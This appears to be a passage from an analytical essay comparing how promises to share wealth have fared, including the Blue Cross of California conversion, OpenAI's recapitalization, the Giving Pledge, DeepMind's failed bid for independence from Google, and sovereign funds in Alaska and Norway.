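Blue Cross of California, a nonprofit health insurer, had received tax advantages for decades. In 1993 it moved most of its business into a for-profit subsidiary, WellPoint Health Networks, and sold about a fifth of the subsidiary's stock to the public. Blue Cross argued that it owed nothing to charity because it had only reorganised and was still a nonprofit.

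Consumer groups and state legislators objected that investors and managers could end up with wealth that belonged to the public. California's Department of Corporations, which regulated health plans, had allowed the reorganisation but came to agree, and insisted that the full value of the nonprofit's assets should go to charity. When Blue Cross completed its conversion in 1996, two new foundations received cash and WellPoint stock worth more than $3 billion in total.

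The California HealthCare Foundation took the insurer's stock, sold it over several years, and passed most of the proceeds to the larger California Endowment. Both foundations still fund health programmes in the state, and they could continue even if the insurer failed because they no longer depend on its shares.

OpenAI's recapitalization also turned a nonprofit's claim on a business into an endowment, but the regulators used a different method.

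| | Blue Cross of California | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| What the nonprofit had | About 80% of WellPoint's stock | Control, and all profits above investors' caps |
| How to value it | The market price of WellPoint's shares | Private estimates of future profits and unpublished caps |
| What charity received | The full value of the nonprofit's assets | 26% of the company and a warrant |
| Who received it | Two new, independent foundations | The existing nonprofit, with largely the same board as the company |
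| What happened to the stock | The foundations sold it | The Foundation has kept most of its wealth in it |
| Control of the company | Charity gave it up | The Foundation kept it |

California's regulators had an easier job in 1996, because anyone could look up the price of WellPoint's shares. OpenAI's regulators had to value a claim that might be worth nothing or trillions of dollars. They could still have published an independent valuation, or required the nonprofit to appoint directors with no connection to the company before negotiating.

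OpenAI's nonprofit gained by keeping control, whereas the Blue Cross foundations cannot stop WellPoint's successor from raising premiums. But the foundations have a safer income and no financial reason to treat the insurer leniently. A charity that wants both control and financial independence from the company could keep special voting shares, as the OpenAI Foundation has, while selling much of its ordinary stock.

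The Blue Cross case also shows that the outcome can depend on someone outside the company. The charities got their money because an official with authority over the deal took up the public's claim, years after Blue Cross had denied that any such claim existed.

### What signers of the Giving Pledge have given

Bill Gates, Melinda French Gates and Warren Buffett launched the Giving Pledge in 2010. Signers promise to give at least half of their wealth to charity, during their lives or in their wills. By mid-2025, 256 individuals, couples and families had signed. The promise is moral, not legal, as Lutz (2025) notes in *Bill and Melinda French Gates and Warren Buffett’s Giving Pledge*, so signers can choose their own causes and change their minds. Anthropic's founders can also revoke their pledges, according to *Anthropic’s founders’ 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion* (Sataua,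 2026).

The most detailed count comes from the Institute for Policy Studies, a left-wing think tank. Collins, DeVaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Giving Pledge at 15*, looked mainly at the 57 American individuals, couples and families who signed in the first year. They estimated the fraction each had given as

G/(G + W),

where G is everything the signer has given and W is what they have left. The 32 who were alive and still billionaires had given an average of 17.8%. Only Laura and John Arnold had passed 50%, with $4.76 billion given and $2.93 billion left. Of the 22 American signers who had died, eight had given at least half, and the average was 43%.

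Signers have given a great deal of money, but most have gained wealth faster than they have given it away. The combined wealth of the 32 billionaires had risen 166% since 2010, after inflation.

These figures somewhat understate the signers' generosity. Suppose a woman with $10 billion gives away half, and the $5 billion she keeps grows to $20 billion. The formula puts her giving at 20% instead of 50%. The 17.8% average also leaves out seven early signers who were no longer billionaires, largely because they had given so much away. And living signers haven't broken their promise, since they can still keep it in their wills.

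The results for signers who have died are a better test, but they contain errors. Collins and colleagues count 22 of these signers, but say that eight met the pledge and 13 did not, which makes 21. They also say that all 22 were worth a total of $43.4 billion when they died, yet give a figure of $59 billion for just 14 of them. The finding that many fell short may well be right, but the exact average is doubtful.

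The Giving Pledge told Lutz that the report relied on incomplete data and left out gifts to foundations. The report acknowledges that its record is incomplete because donors can give anonymously, but it does count gifts to foundations, which make up about 80% of the $206 billion it attributes to the first signers. Collins worries that this money could stay in the foundations for years. He told the Chronicle of Philanthropy that the result would be "huge amounts of money parked in family-controlled foundations". But the living signers' foundations paid out a median of 9.2% of their assets in 2023, well above the legal minimum of about 5%.

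A promise to give away a percentage of one's wealth also leaves room to argue about which wealth counts. Albert Lee Ueltschi, who made his fortune in aviation training, signed the Giving Pledge a month before he died in 2012. He had already moved about half of his assets into trusts for his heirs, which left an estate of $2.1 billion. He gave about $400 million to charity in total. Under his will, charities would have received nothing if there had been no estate tax when he died.

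It is hard to tell whether the pledge has made anyone more generous. George Soros never signed it and has given away 76% of his fortune, compared with 30% for Buffett, according to Forbes figures cited by Fortune (2026). Buffett has given more in dollars. People who already planned to give may be the most likely to sign, and some would probably have given as much anyway.

### DeepMind's attempt to become independent

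When Google bought DeepMind, a London AI company, in 2014, DeepMind's founders sought a promise about control. They reportedly got Google to agree to an ethics board and a ban on military use of DeepMind's technology. Google never named the board's members, and the board reportedly met only once.

DeepMind's founders spent years negotiating for a legal structure that would keep Google from having sole control of powerful AI. They wanted an independent board and a form of company that nonprofits often use, with Google continuing to fund the work. The Wall Street Journal reported in May 2021 that Google had ended the talks and that DeepMind would stay under its control. Google merged DeepMind with its other main AI laboratory in 2023. In 2025, Google dropped a public commitment not to develop AI for weapons or surveillance.

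Google had little reason to agree to an independent structure for DeepMind. It already owned all of DeepMind's shares and was covering losses of hundreds of millions of pounds a year. The founders could have resigned, but would have had to leave behind their models and much of their computing power. They had the most bargaining power before the sale, when they could have refused to sign until the structure was in place.

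DeepMind shows that a company can share benefits generously without giving anyone else control. In 2022 it released predicted structures for more than 200 million proteins, which scientists anywhere can use for free. Its co-founder Demis Hassabis has gained influence inside Google because he now runs the combined laboratory, Google DeepMind, but Google can remove him from that job.

### What the kept promises had in common

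The table compares the cases on three safeguards that the theory of commitment recommends.

| Case | Had assets moved beyond the promiser's reach? | Formula or discretion? | Could recipients vote? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alaska | The principal had, but not the earnings | A formula that politicians can ignore | Yes | A payment every year, but below the formula since 2016 |
| Norway | No, parliament can spend the fund | A percentage guideline | Current citizens, but not future ones | Spending mostly below the limit |
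| Danish foundations | Yes | The foundation's board decides | No | Long-lived companies and regular grants |
| Blue Cross | Only after the regulator insisted | Full value of the assets | Only for state officials | More than $3 billion for charity |
| Giving Pledge | Only the gifts already made | Half of a signer's wealth, at a time they choose | No | Large gifts, but most early signers below half |
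| DeepMind | No | Google decided | No | No independence |

The best predictor of whether a promise to share wealth was kept seems to be whether the assets were transferred. Alaska is the clearest example, because the same politicians have left the protected principal alone but used the unprotected earnings for other things. By this standard, the OpenAI Foundation's stock is fairly secure, Anthropic's Public Benefit Fund is less so, and the Anthropic founders' pledges are the least secure.

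Formulas have a mixed record. Alaska's formula was precise and part of state law, but it failed once the state needed the money. Norway's has less legal force but has lasted 25 years. A formula helps only if someone can and will object when a payment falls short.

Votes don't explain the results well either. Alaskans could vote and still lost most of what the formula promised them, while Danish foundations support researchers who have no vote in them. Votes might matter more against a company that wants to keep the money for its shareholders than against a legislature that wants to spend it on other things the same voters need.

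Six well-known cases can't prove what makes promises last. Famous funds tend to be the ones that survived, while bad investments and overspending used up most of the fund that Nauru, a small Pacific island, had built from phosphate mining. Also, Norway and Denmark have trustworthy courts and little corruption, which might have protected their promises under almost any rules.

Oil wealth is also easier to share than an AI company's. Oil stays in the ground until someone pays for permission to extract it, and Alaska and Norway could collect that money without taking anything from a company's founders. An AI company's value depends heavily on staff who can leave, computing power it must keep buying, and its managers' daily decisions.

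Norway turned its oil money into shares in thousands of foreign companies, so its fund no longer depends only on oil. A public fund that owned AI stock could protect itself in the same way by selling some of the stock and buying other investments. But each sale would reduce the public's share of the gains from any later AI boom, along with any votes the shares carried.
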